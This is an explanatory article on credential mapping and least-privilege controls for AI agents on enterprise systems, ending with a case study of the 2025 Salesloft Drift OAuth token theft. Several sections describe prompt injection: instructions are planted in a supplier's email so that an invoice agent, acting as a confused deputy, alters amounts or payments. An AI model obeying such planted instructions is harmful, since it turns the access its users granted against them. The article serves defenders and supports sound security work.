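# Credential mapping and least-privilege controls for AI agents on enterprise systems

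## How AI agents get access to company systems

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a company, those tools might search a mailbox, query a database or change a record in the accounting system. Each system requires a credential, which is anything it accepts as proof of who is calling, and then applies its own rules about what that caller may do. Credential mapping means recording which agent holds which credential and what each credential allows. Least-privilege controls limit that access to what the agent's work requires. Security engineers developed these ideas for people and for programs with fixed behaviour, and they only partly suit AI agents.

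### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's email about invoice 4127 and correct the amount in the accounting system. The table shows how one plausible set-up would handle this request.

| Step | Credential | What the receiving system checks |
|---|---|---|
| The employee opens the agent's chat window | Her password and a code from her phone | The company's identity service compares both with its records and starts a login session |
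| The agent sends her request to the AI model | An API key that belongs to the company | The model provider checks that the key is valid |
| The agent asks for access to her mailbox | Its own certificate, plus a token from her session | The identity service checks both, looks for her consent, and issues an OAuth token for reading mail |
| The agent fetches the supplier's email | The OAuth token | The mail service checks who issued the token, when it expires, what it permits and whose mailbox it covers |
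| The model reads the email and decides to change £1,200 to £1,150 | None | Nothing; the decision takes place inside the agent |
| The agent writes the new amount | The password of a service account | The accounting system checks the password and whether that account may edit invoices |

The accounting system accepts the change because it receives a valid password for an account that is allowed to edit invoices. No system in this chain checks whether the supplier asked for £1,150, or whether the employee wanted only this invoice changed.

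### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictures every protected object behind a wall with a door and a guard. The guard must reliably identify whoever arrives and know who has permission to enter. The paper calls the entity that holds permissions a "principal" and treats it as the unit of accountability, where an investigation starts when something goes wrong.

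A caller can pass the identity check and still do something that nobody permitted. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one recipient, Alice. The policy records both limits correctly, but the system issues the agent a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service correctly validates the credential and delivers the message, because it never received either limit. The service account in the invoice example has the same defect, since it can edit every invoice although the employee asked for a change to only one.

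### The credentials agents use

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each call. Anyone who has the string can use it from anywhere, often until someone cancels it. The receiving system can usually identify the account the key belongs to, but not the program that sent it.

An OAuth access token lets one application act in another after a user or an administrator consents. The token is limited to stated permissions, called scopes, such as "read mail" or "send mail". Access tokens commonly expire within hours, but an application may hold a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Agents that work in the background for a user depend on refresh tokens.

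A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The program still needs a credential, such as a password, key or certificate, to sign in to it. Several programs often share one account, and the log then doesn't show which of them took an action.

A program with a certificate proves its identity by signing a message with a private key. The key never crosses the network, so it is harder to steal than a password. Microsoft warns against using client secrets, which are in effect passwords for applications, for agents in production. It prefers managed identities, where the cloud platform stores and renews the credential, but also accepts certificates.

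Finally, an agent can use a person's own login session. An agent that operates someone's web browser can use every account that person is already signed in to, with all of their permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) classes this as impersonation because the outside service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. The service's log records the agent's actions under the person's name only.

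### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can act with authority a user delegates to it, under its own identity, or with its builder's credentials. The choice determines which name appears in the log, and Entra, Microsoft's identity service, records this difference.

When the invoice agent reads the employee's mail, it uses delegated authority, which engineers call acting "on behalf of" a user. The token contains both the user's identity and the agent's, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats as the decisive improvement over impersonation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says the receiving service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, identify the person it acts for, and confirm that it has permission for the specific action.

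Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* shows the traces left when an agent acts for a user. In his May 2026 test for the security company Red Canary, an agent emailed an outside address on his behalf with the subject "Here is your invoice". The agent could do only what both its own permissions and his allowed. Its token still let it read, write and send mail, change mailbox settings, and read every group in the organisation.

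The mail record named both the agent and Graeber, as delegated access is meant to ensure. However, it gave a Microsoft server as the origin of the message, and Graeber found the real network address only by matching identifiers against a separate log of API calls. The sign-in log has no field showing that an agent acted on someone's behalf, so an analyst has to infer it from two values, one marking the caller as an agent and the other marking the account behind it as human. The log also counted multi-factor authentication as satisfied because the token already carried a claim to that effect. Microsoft classes these as non-interactive sign-ins, which need no password or code from the user at the time. The two names are therefore good evidence that Graeber had authorised this agent at some point, but weak evidence that he wanted this email sent. He gave consent about 21 minutes before the message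 in the test, and in a company the gap could be months.

An agent that reconciles invoices overnight has no user to act for, so it normally runs under its own identity. According to Microsoft, such an agent must authenticate with Entra, obtain its own tokens and receive permissions from an administrator. Entra lists its sign-ins with those of other applications, and a field marks the caller as an agent. Some agents also have their own user account, for instance because they need a mailbox. Their sign-ins appear with those of human users and carry a different marker. In both cases the log identifies the agent but no human, so the company needs a separate record of the agent's owner and purpose.

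The markers also don't identify every agent. Microsoft defines the value "notAgentic" as a standard application, user or service principal (the account an application has inside one organisation). Because the value describes the account rather than the software using it, an agent that runs on an ordinary application account, or in a person's browser session, will look like any other application or person.

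In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the builder (or "maker") can connect a tool to an agent with her own login, and the agent then uses that login whoever the user is. Microsoft warns that users may retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. If a finance manager builds an invoice agent this way and an intern uses it, the accounting system authenticates the finance manager and logs only her name. An investigator would need the agent platform's records to identify the intern.

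Microsoft recommends reserving maker credentials, which belong to the agent's author, for low-risk tools, such as one that fetches a weather forecast, and requiring the user's own login where access to data must depend on who is asking. Copilot Studio nevertheless enables both options by default. An administrator can turn off maker credentials, but every tool call then needs a user present to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail.

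### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Under this principle, the invoice agent's account could correct amounts but could not delete invoices or change a supplier's bank details.

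Least privilege limits a program's authority but does not ensure that the program uses it for the right party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not need permission to write to that file because the compiler had it.

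A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, which it had no way to keep apart.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a supplier's email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no built-in way to tell them apart.

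The attacker in that case has no account in the accounting system, but the agent does, so it can become the deputy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Delegated authority would reduce the harm without removing it. If the employee and the agent may both change bank details, the intersection of their permissions includes that action, and an injected instruction can exploit it.

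Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The Record, a news site on computer security, reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models, and Hardy's example suggests why. His remedy relies on a programmer to decide in advance which authority serves which purpose. In an agent, the model makes that decision as it runs, based partly on text that an attacker may have written. Narrow capabilities would still limit what an agent could do after a bad decision, but they would not stop it from choosing the wrong capability from those it holds. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning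 over growing AI prompt injection risks* also warns that defenders may never fully mitigate prompt injection, which makes it matter more how much authority the agent has.

### Why agents strain rules written for fixed programs

A conventional program that copies invoice data every night makes the same few calls each time, so its developer can identify them from the code and request exactly those permissions. An agent starts from a goal, and the access it needs depends on what it finds while working. An email from a supplier may mention a credit note in a shared folder, which the agent then needs to open. The credit note may carry a new company name, in which case the agent also needs access to the supplier register.

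Zhou and Zhang describe the problem as one of timing, because somebody has to grant an agent authority before its plan is complete. The grant must leave room for discovery but still limit what the agent does next. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, likewise argue that static, handwritten access policies soon become inadequate because an agent's plan changes with each new fact.

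Builders tend to give AI agents broad access at the start, and existing standards encourage this. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a user is present to consent and that access is delegated only once, from one application to one service. Those assumptions fail when an agent runs while the user is away or passes part of a task to another agent. Without changes to the protocol, the builder ends up letting the agent reuse the user's own token or giving it a broad API key that never changes, and either choice obscures who did what.

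Ordinary testing adds to the pressure to grant agents too much access, because a missing permission makes a task fail on the first day, while a surplus one causes no visible trouble. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same asymmetry in the design of protection mechanisms, where a mistake that refuses access is found quickly but one that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use.

An agent can have more access than its task needs even when its permissions exactly match its plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records on the company's own machines. The other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the task doesn't need the extra access. They therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π that satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions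 the plan requires and G is the set available under the current grant. The agent should ask for more permissions only if it can't find such a plan. This condition restricts the agent only while G is small. If a builder has granted every permission at the start, every plan satisfies the condition, including the one that sends the data outside.

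## Building a credential map, worked through for one agent

A credential map consists of three relations, each simple enough to record in a spreadsheet. "Holds" links an agent to a credential. For example, the invoice agent holds the password for the accounting service account. "Allows" links a credential to an operation on a resource. In this case, the password allows its holder to write invoices in the accounting system. "Contains" links a resource to any credential readable inside it, such as a key that an engineer left in an old configuration file.

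Holds and Allows mostly reflect decisions, because somebody issued the credential and somebody set its permissions. Contains mostly covers credentials that were left in data by accident, and no administration page lists those. An agent that reads the configuration file can use the key in it, even though no administrator gave it that access. Thieves also use keys they find in stolen records, as in the Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025.

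### Where the entries come from

A company has to gather the entries from several systems, and each leaves something out.

| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Holds: agents' accounts, their certificates and secrets, and the consents users gave | Agents that use a person's login, or an API key from another system |
| Cloud permissions | Allows, for storage, servers and databases in that cloud | Permissions that hosted applications manage themselves |
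| Secrets store, a service that keeps credentials and gives them to approved programs | Holds: which program may fetch which credential | Copies that a program or person made after fetching one |
| Administration pages of hosted applications | Holds and Allows, for API keys and connected applications | Often, which program uses a given key |
| Secret scans of code | Contains, for code repositories | Mailboxes, shared drives and keys in unfamiliar formats |
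| Configuration files on laptops | Holds and Contains, for agents that employees run themselves | Laptops that the company doesn't manage |
| Logs | Credentials in actual use, including any that nobody recorded | Credentials that nobody has used yet |

The secrets store is also a resource, with a Contains entry for each credential in it. If a builder lets an agent read the whole store, the agent can obtain every credential there, even if the builder meant to give it only one.

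Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) advises defenders to find out who controls each agent identity, how it authenticates and what it can access. Control is easy to overlook because Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and Datadog Security Labs warns that whoever controls the blueprint controls every agent identity that belongs to it. If one blueprint covers forty agents, an engineer who can add a password to it has the access of all forty, and the map should list that engineer under each agent.

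Hosted applications cause a different gap, because the credential often belongs to neither the agent nor its user. For example, maker credentials in Copilot Studio can give access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) by the security company SpecterOps. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* adds two more cases. A workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, may run on connections embedded in it, whoever triggers it. Agents in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, may share one identity that belongs to the whole project. A map compiled from each user's permissions would miss all of these routes.

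The same key may turn up in a secrets store, a laptop file and a log under three different names. To show that these are copies of one key, the map can store a fingerprint of each, a short value that a one-way function computes from the key. It shouldn't store the keys themselves, since anyone who read the map could then use every key in it.

### Computing what the agent can reach

With the three relations in place, a short procedure finds everything the agent could act on:

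1. List the credentials the agent holds.
2. Add every resource on which a listed credential allows some operation.
3. Wherever a listed credential allows reading, add the credentials that the resource contains to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither adds anything.

In symbols, let C₀ be the set of credentials the agent holds. For any set of credentials C, let R(C) be the resources on which some credential in C allows an operation, and let K(C) be the credentials inside the resources that some credential in C allows the agent to read. Each pass then computes

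C₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = Cᵢ ∪ K(Cᵢ)

and the set is complete once a pass leaves it unchanged. Call this final set C*. The direct reach is R(C₀), the resources the agent can act on with the credentials assigned to it. The indirect reach is R(C*) minus R(C₀), which leaves the resources that it could act on only with credentials it found along the way. Graph-based research defines the consequences of a malicious action in much the same way. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of security work on AI agents, it takes the "impact scope" to be all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph.

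In step 3, if a credential only lets the agent write files to a folder, the folder is within the agent's reach, but any keys in it stay off the list because the agent can't read them.

### The invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent holds three credentials: an OAuth token for the employee's mailbox, the password for the accounting service account, and a key for the company's cloud storage. The storage has two buckets (named containers for files), one for scanned invoices and one used as an archive. Together the credentials grant six permissions.

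| Credential | Operation | Resource | Used in the past 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | Read mail | Mailbox | Yes |
| Service account password | Read invoices | Accounting system | Yes |
| Service account password | Write invoices | Accounting system | Yes |
| Service account password | Write payments | Accounting system | No |
| Storage key | Read files | Invoice bucket | Yes |
| Storage key | Read files | Archive bucket | No |

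A secret scan also found a database administrator's key in an old file in the archive. The key allows every operation on the production database. The scan found no credentials anywhere else.

On the first pass, the three credentials give access to the mailbox, the accounting system and the two buckets. The agent can read all four resources, and the archive contains the administrator's key, so that key becomes the fourth credential on the list. On the second pass, the key adds access to the production database. The third pass adds nothing, so the procedure stops. The agent's direct reach is the first four resources, and its indirect reach is the database.

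The logs show that the agent used four of its six permissions in 90 days. If an administrator removes the other two, the result changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 6 | 4 |
| Credentials held | 3 | 3 |
| Direct reach | Mailbox, accounting system, both buckets | Mailbox, accounting system, invoice bucket |
| Indirect reach | Production database | None |

Removing read access to the archive cuts off the agent's access to the archive and its path to the database. Removing permission to write payments doesn't change the number of resources the agent can reach, because it still uses the accounting system for invoices. But this second change may be more valuable, since an agent that misreads an email, or follows instructions someone planted in it, can no longer send money directly. A company that counts only resources would see no benefit from this change, so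 the map has to list operations separately.

The number of credentials is an even poorer guide, because it stays at three throughout. Reviewers who checked only whether the agent still needed each credential would approve all three and leave the path to the database open.

Removing the agent's access to the archive also leaves the administrator's key in the file. Any other agent or employee who can read the archive can still use the key to reach the database, and the invoice agent may have read the file before the 90 days began. Canceling the key, issuing a new one and deleting the file is a better fix because it closes this path for everyone. The administrator should still remove the agent's access, because the archive may contain other keys that the scan missed.

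The empty cell for indirect reach is therefore only as reliable as the scan. Mailboxes are a likely weak point, because people email each other passwords and code scans don't cover mail. If a colleague emails the new database key to the employee next week, the agent can reach the database again through its permission to read the employee's mail, which it needs and uses every day.

### Permissions that only look unused

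Cloud providers sell or include tools that compare the permissions granted with those used, and the gap can be large. Google Cloud gives the example of a user who receives the Project Editor role, which carries more than two thousand permissions, when a project starts. An agent with that role that used four permissions would be using less than 0.2% of them.

AWS Security Hub runs this comparison automatically. According to *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the service checks every user and role (a set of permissions a person or program can take on) against activity logs from the past 90 days. It reports roles, passwords, access keys and individual permissions that nobody used, and it can draft a narrower policy that keeps only the permissions that were used. Customers can't change the 90-day period. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* gives 90 days as the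 maximum for its own tool.

A 90-day review window is too short for accounting. If the invoice agent reads the archive only on the day of the annual audit, a review on a random date has about a 25% chance (90/365) of covering that day. About three reviews in four would therefore mark the permission as unused. The window can even miss a quarterly task. July to September has 92 days, so a review on 30 September misses a task that last ran on 1 July.

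AWS also keeps a longer but less detailed record of which services an identity last used. It goes back at least 400 days, which would cover a yearly audit. However, both of the invoice agent's buckets are in the same storage service, S3, so the agent's daily reading of invoices would keep S3 marked as used whether or not it ever opened the archive.

AWS also records when individual actions were last used, but it leaves out reads of single files in S3, which the company needs to know about to decide whether to keep the archive permission. To fill in the last column of the example table, the company would have to turn on separate logging for file access. The standard log service's event history goes back only 90 days, according to AWS, so a company that wants a year of evidence about single operations has to store the logs itself.

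The service-level record also includes attempts that AWS refused, so an agent that repeatedly tries a service without success will appear to use it. According to the same documentation, the record of last use excludes iam:PassRole, a permission that lets a caller assign a role to a cloud service. An agent could use this permission to start a server with more access than the agent itself has, and its use of the permission would not appear in the record.

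Use is also weak evidence of need. Suppose a vague request in August led the agent to search every bucket it could read. The archive permission would then count as used, and a tool that removes only unused permissions would leave the path to the database in place. Google Cloud's recommender applies machine learning to usage data to estimate what a user needs, but past behaviour cannot establish what next year's audit will require. The agent's owner can establish this by listing the task each permission serves and how often that task runs. An administrator could then restore archive access for the week of the audit. If both forget, the audit will fail and they will discover the mistake that day.

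### Working out what a credential really allows

The Allows relation looks like a plain list in the example, but companies rarely assign permissions one by one. An agent has a role, the role may include other roles, and rules elsewhere may take away part of what they grant. A simplified formula for the result is

E = (G ∩ L) \ D

where G is everything the agent's roles grant, L is the limit that the organisation sets for all its accounts, and D is whatever an explicit rule denies.

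Suppose the invoice agent's role includes a second role, "storage reader", which grants read access to every bucket, including the archive. A deny rule blocks the archive unless the request comes from the office network. A reviewer who checks only the agent's own role would understate its reach, because the access to the archive comes from the nested role. If the reviewer follows the nested role but misses the deny rule, they may overstate it. Whether the agent can read the archive depends on where it runs, so the answer changes if an engineer moves it from a cloud server to a machine in the office.

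AWS handles such combinations with formal logic. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that its Zelkova component translates access policies into logical statements and passes them to solvers, programs that determine whether any request could satisfy a set of conditions. For access inside a company, the analyser considers the policies attached to the user or role, those attached to the resource, and the limits that the organisation imposes, then reports the permissions that remain. This is far more reliable than reading policies by eye, but the customer must first choose which resources to analyse, and the analysis won't report who can reach a production database that nobody selected. The internal analysis also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

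Google Cloud's role recommendations cover less because they are based only on its main permission system. They leave out access control lists, which are permissions attached to individual resources, and the separate permissions of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Google advises customers who use either to take extra care when reviewing a recommendation.

When AWS's analyser can't fully determine whether a policy opens a resource to outsiders, it reports access that may not exist, to miss as little real access as possible. This approach also suits a credential map, provided each uncertain entry is labelled. Without labels, an administrator who finds several false paths may stop investigating the real ones.

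Permissions also change while the company is compiling the map. AWS may need 30 minutes to analyse a changed policy on a resource, and it picks up some organisation-wide limits only at the next periodic scan, within 24 hours. A map rebuilt each night can miss an agent created in the morning and deleted in the afternoon. Each entry therefore needs a date, and a detection rule that compares sign-ins with the map has to allow for credentials issued since the last update.

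### Why the procedure always finishes

The general problem of determining what a program could eventually gain access to has no complete solution. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

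Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a particular right can leak. They showed how a table of permissions can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next one, and the cell's symbol becomes a right that the subject has over itself. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will.

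In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, neither of which affects its undecidability result. They also found that the paper's formal definition counts a right as leaked if a subject loses it and later gets it back. A company would more naturally ask whether an agent can obtain a right it lacked at the start, and they proved that this question is also undecidable.

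The reach procedure avoids the problem by solving a narrower one on a frozen copy of the permissions. The copy contains a fixed number of credentials, m. The agent starts with at least one, so at most m − 1 passes can add another. After those, one pass may add only resources, and the next adds nothing, so the procedure stops after at most m + 1 passes. The example has four credentials and the agent already holds three, so at most one pass can add a credential.

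Harrison and colleagues showed that the safety question is decidable when commands can't create subjects or objects, but that it is still among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Such problems can take impractically long. Part of the difficulty is that commands may delete rights, so their order matters. The reach procedure avoids this because it never removes a credential from the list, and a program can run it in time roughly proportional to the number of entries in the map.

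Banning deletion would not have been enough without the freeze. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that safety stays undecidable in systems where nothing can be deleted but subjects can still create other subjects, even if each command tests only two rights. It becomes decidable when each command tests only one.

Another way to get an answer is to restrict how rights can spread. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Their take-grant model represents permissions as a graph. If x has a "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has. If x has a "grant" right over y, x can pass its own rights to y. Subjects can also give up rights and create any number of new items, but rights spread only along chains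 of take and grant links, so a program can check for a suitable chain instead of trying every sequence of steps.

The invoice agent's path to the database fits the take rule because the archive contains a key with rights over the database, and an agent that can read the archive can take those rights. The reach procedure has no counterpart to the grant rule, so if a colleague or another agent sends the invoice agent a credential in a chat message, the map won't show it until someone records it. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a thesis, concludes that an extended version of the take-grant model can find security flaws in existing computer systems.

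### Access graphs in use

BloodHound, a program that SpecterOps maintains, applies this kind of analysis to company networks. According to SpecterOps' *BloodHound Community Edition*, it reveals hidden and often unintended relationships in Azure and in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a network's accounts and computers. Attackers use it to find paths through those relationships, and defenders use it to find and remove the same paths.

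BloodHound draws a one-way link wherever control of one item lets an attacker take control of another. In an example from SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, a service desk can reset Bob's password without knowing the old one, so a link runs from the service desk to Bob. An attacker who controls the service desk can therefore use everything Bob has access to. BloodHound's links for Azure include the ability to retrieve secrets, keys and certificates, which corresponds to the Contains relation.

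The list also includes permission to add a new secret to an application. An agent with this permission can create a credential that doesn't exist yet, which a map of only existing credentials would miss. BloodHound treats the permission as a path to the application, as if the agent already had the new secret. A credential map can do the same by linking the agent to the application. The mapping process can still finish because it doesn't have to add every secret the agent could create.

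Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. In BloodHound's standard case, two directory permissions together let an attacker copy password data from the network's central directory, though neither is enough alone. BloodHound first looks for accounts with both permissions, then adds a single link for the combined ability. The reach procedure described above considers one credential at a time and would miss such pairs. A fuller version would check after each pass whether the credentials on the list jointly allow something new. It would still come to an end, because it would only add entries.

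SpecterOps (2026) announced in July that the commercial edition of BloodHound would cover AWS and Entra's agent identities in the same graph as GitHub, Active Directory and several other systems. The agent extension was still in preview. A shared graph is useful because paths often cross between systems, and the team that runs each system sees only its own part. The announcement gives no figures on how many real paths the product finds or misses. The company would probably still need its secret scan for the invoice agent, since none of the Azure and Active Directory links in SpecterOps' documentation represents a key in an ordinary file.

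### When one agent's output is another's input

A complete map of one agent's credentials can still omit what that agent can cause other agents to do. Suppose the company has a second agent that reads approved invoices and pays them. The invoice agent no longer has permission to write payments, but it can still change £1,200 to £12,000 on an invoice, and the payment agent may then pay the larger amount. Both agents would have used only the credentials that the map assigns to them.

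*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates two graphs for this reason. One records who has passed authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. A credential map belongs to the authority graph. The altered amount and an instruction planted in a supplier's email both travel through the information graph.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to put such influence on a map. The preprint draws a link from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the graph manageable, it retains a link only if the agents' permissions also lie far enough apart in the company's structure. For two actions, the distance is

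d = F × 2^(−(2D + 1))

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. The whole company has depth 0 and each department has depth 1. Two resources in different departments are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, and two in the same department at most 0.25. When agents meet through a shared resource, the figure that counts is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The company chooses the threshold that this figure must reach.

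A threshold of 0.5 would keep influence across departments and ignore influence within them. This is a reasonable way to find a marketing agent that can affect payroll, but it would drop the link between the invoice agent and the payment agent if both work only with finance department resources. Parisel acknowledges that the distance doesn't measure how harmful an operation is, and leaves interactions at a shared resource to ordinary least-privilege controls. The proposal includes an illustrative example but no data from a working company, so it is unclear how many links a useful threshold would leave for people to review.

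A simpler query on the existing map would be enough for the invoice agent. For every resource that an agent can write to, the company can list the other agents that read from it and what they may do next. The list would show that the payment agent reads from the accounting system, so the company could require a person to approve any invoice whose amount has changed.

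## The Salesloft Drift token theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to let visitors contact them. According to The Record, Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, acquired Drift in 2024. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of clients, sales and support requests, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce systems. In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens to export data from hundreds of companies.

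### From a code repository to the customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. The intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stores program code, from March to June. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at AWS and obtained the customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft doesn't explain in its summaries how the intruders first got into the GitHub account or moved from there to AWS.

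| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
| 8–18 August | The intruders export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 27–28 August | Salesforce disables the Drift connection, then all other Salesloft connections |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
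| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's connections, except Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

The theft was wider than Salesloft first thought. Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Google repeated this in its report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), but corrected it two days later. The intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

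Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, a figure that is not limited to confirmed thefts. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes the identity software company Okta among the 700 targets, although the attempt on Okta failed. When that article was published, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the attack affected them. Losses varied. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic support data.

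### Why Salesforce accepted the calls

Each call carried a valid token for an application the customer had approved. An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever presents it, so Salesforce treated the intruders as Drift. Passwords and multi-factor authentication offered no protection because an employee had already passed those checks when connecting Drift. Salesforce stated in its *Security Advisories* that the incident did not stem from a flaw in its core platform.

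The customers' monitoring had the same weakness. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) explains that calls from an approved integration don't set off sign-in alarms and look like normal automation.

Customers could also have set Salesforce to check where the calls came from. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system, but Salesforce refused the connection because Okta had limited access to a set range of network addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Drift had published its address ranges before the attack, so other customers could have set the same limit. Many companies don't set such limits, and Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that doing so can take days or weeks of testing and investigation.

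Okta's address restriction worked because the intruders sent their calls from outside Drift's network. They had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and calls from there might have come from a permitted address. Okta therefore also recommends tying each token to a private key held by the program that requested it, so that a copied token is useless on another machine. This would not stop a thief who found the key on the same server as the token. Okta's products support this method, so it has a commercial interest in recommending it.

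### The keys inside the support records

Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, published a timeline of the intruders' actions in its Salesforce system. They first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August and listed every type of record. Over the next two days they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and looked up the limits on API calls. They returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next morning they exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

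The exported cases contained customers' contact details and messages, but not attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send credentials in support requests, but some paste them in anyway. Its engineers built tools to search the stolen text for strings that matched known key formats or looked random. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving those tokens.

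In credential-map terms, Drift had direct reach into Cloudflare's Salesforce system and indirect reach into any customer account that one of the 104 tokens could open. The indirect path is harder to find than the invoice agent's path to the production database because it crosses between companies. A Cloudflare customer could have mapped all of its own systems and still missed a token that an employee had pasted into a support request two years earlier, and it might not have known that Cloudflare used Drift.

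The figure of 104 covers only tokens that Cloudflare had issued. Support messages can also contain passwords and other companies' keys, so Cloudflare told customers to replace any credential they had sent through its support system. Brightcove, another affected company, gave its customers similar advice.

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruders' main aim was to collect credentials. The intruders searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. On 9 August, three days before they first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they tested an API token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests that it may have come from another Drift customer's records. If so, the intruders were already trying by the second day of the campaign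 to use one company's data to enter another's systems.

### Cancelling credentials across hundreds of companies

The speed of the response depended on who had the power to cancel each kind of credential.

| Credential | Who could cancel it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for every customer at once | They revoked all active tokens on 20 August |
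| Drift Email's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace | Google | Google revoked the tokens and disabled the connection |
| API keys that customers had given Drift | Each customer, in the application that issued the key | Salesloft asked customers to replace them |
| Credentials in the stolen records | The issuer or the customer, once someone had found them | Cloudflare replaced its own 104 tokens and told customers to replace the rest |

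Revoking the tokens centrally ended the intruders' access to Salesforce without waiting for hundreds of administrators to act, but it did not invalidate the credentials they had already copied. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that these stay valid until each customer replaces them (*Forgot about Salesforce data theft?*, 2026). In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands. IT Brew, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reported that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts.

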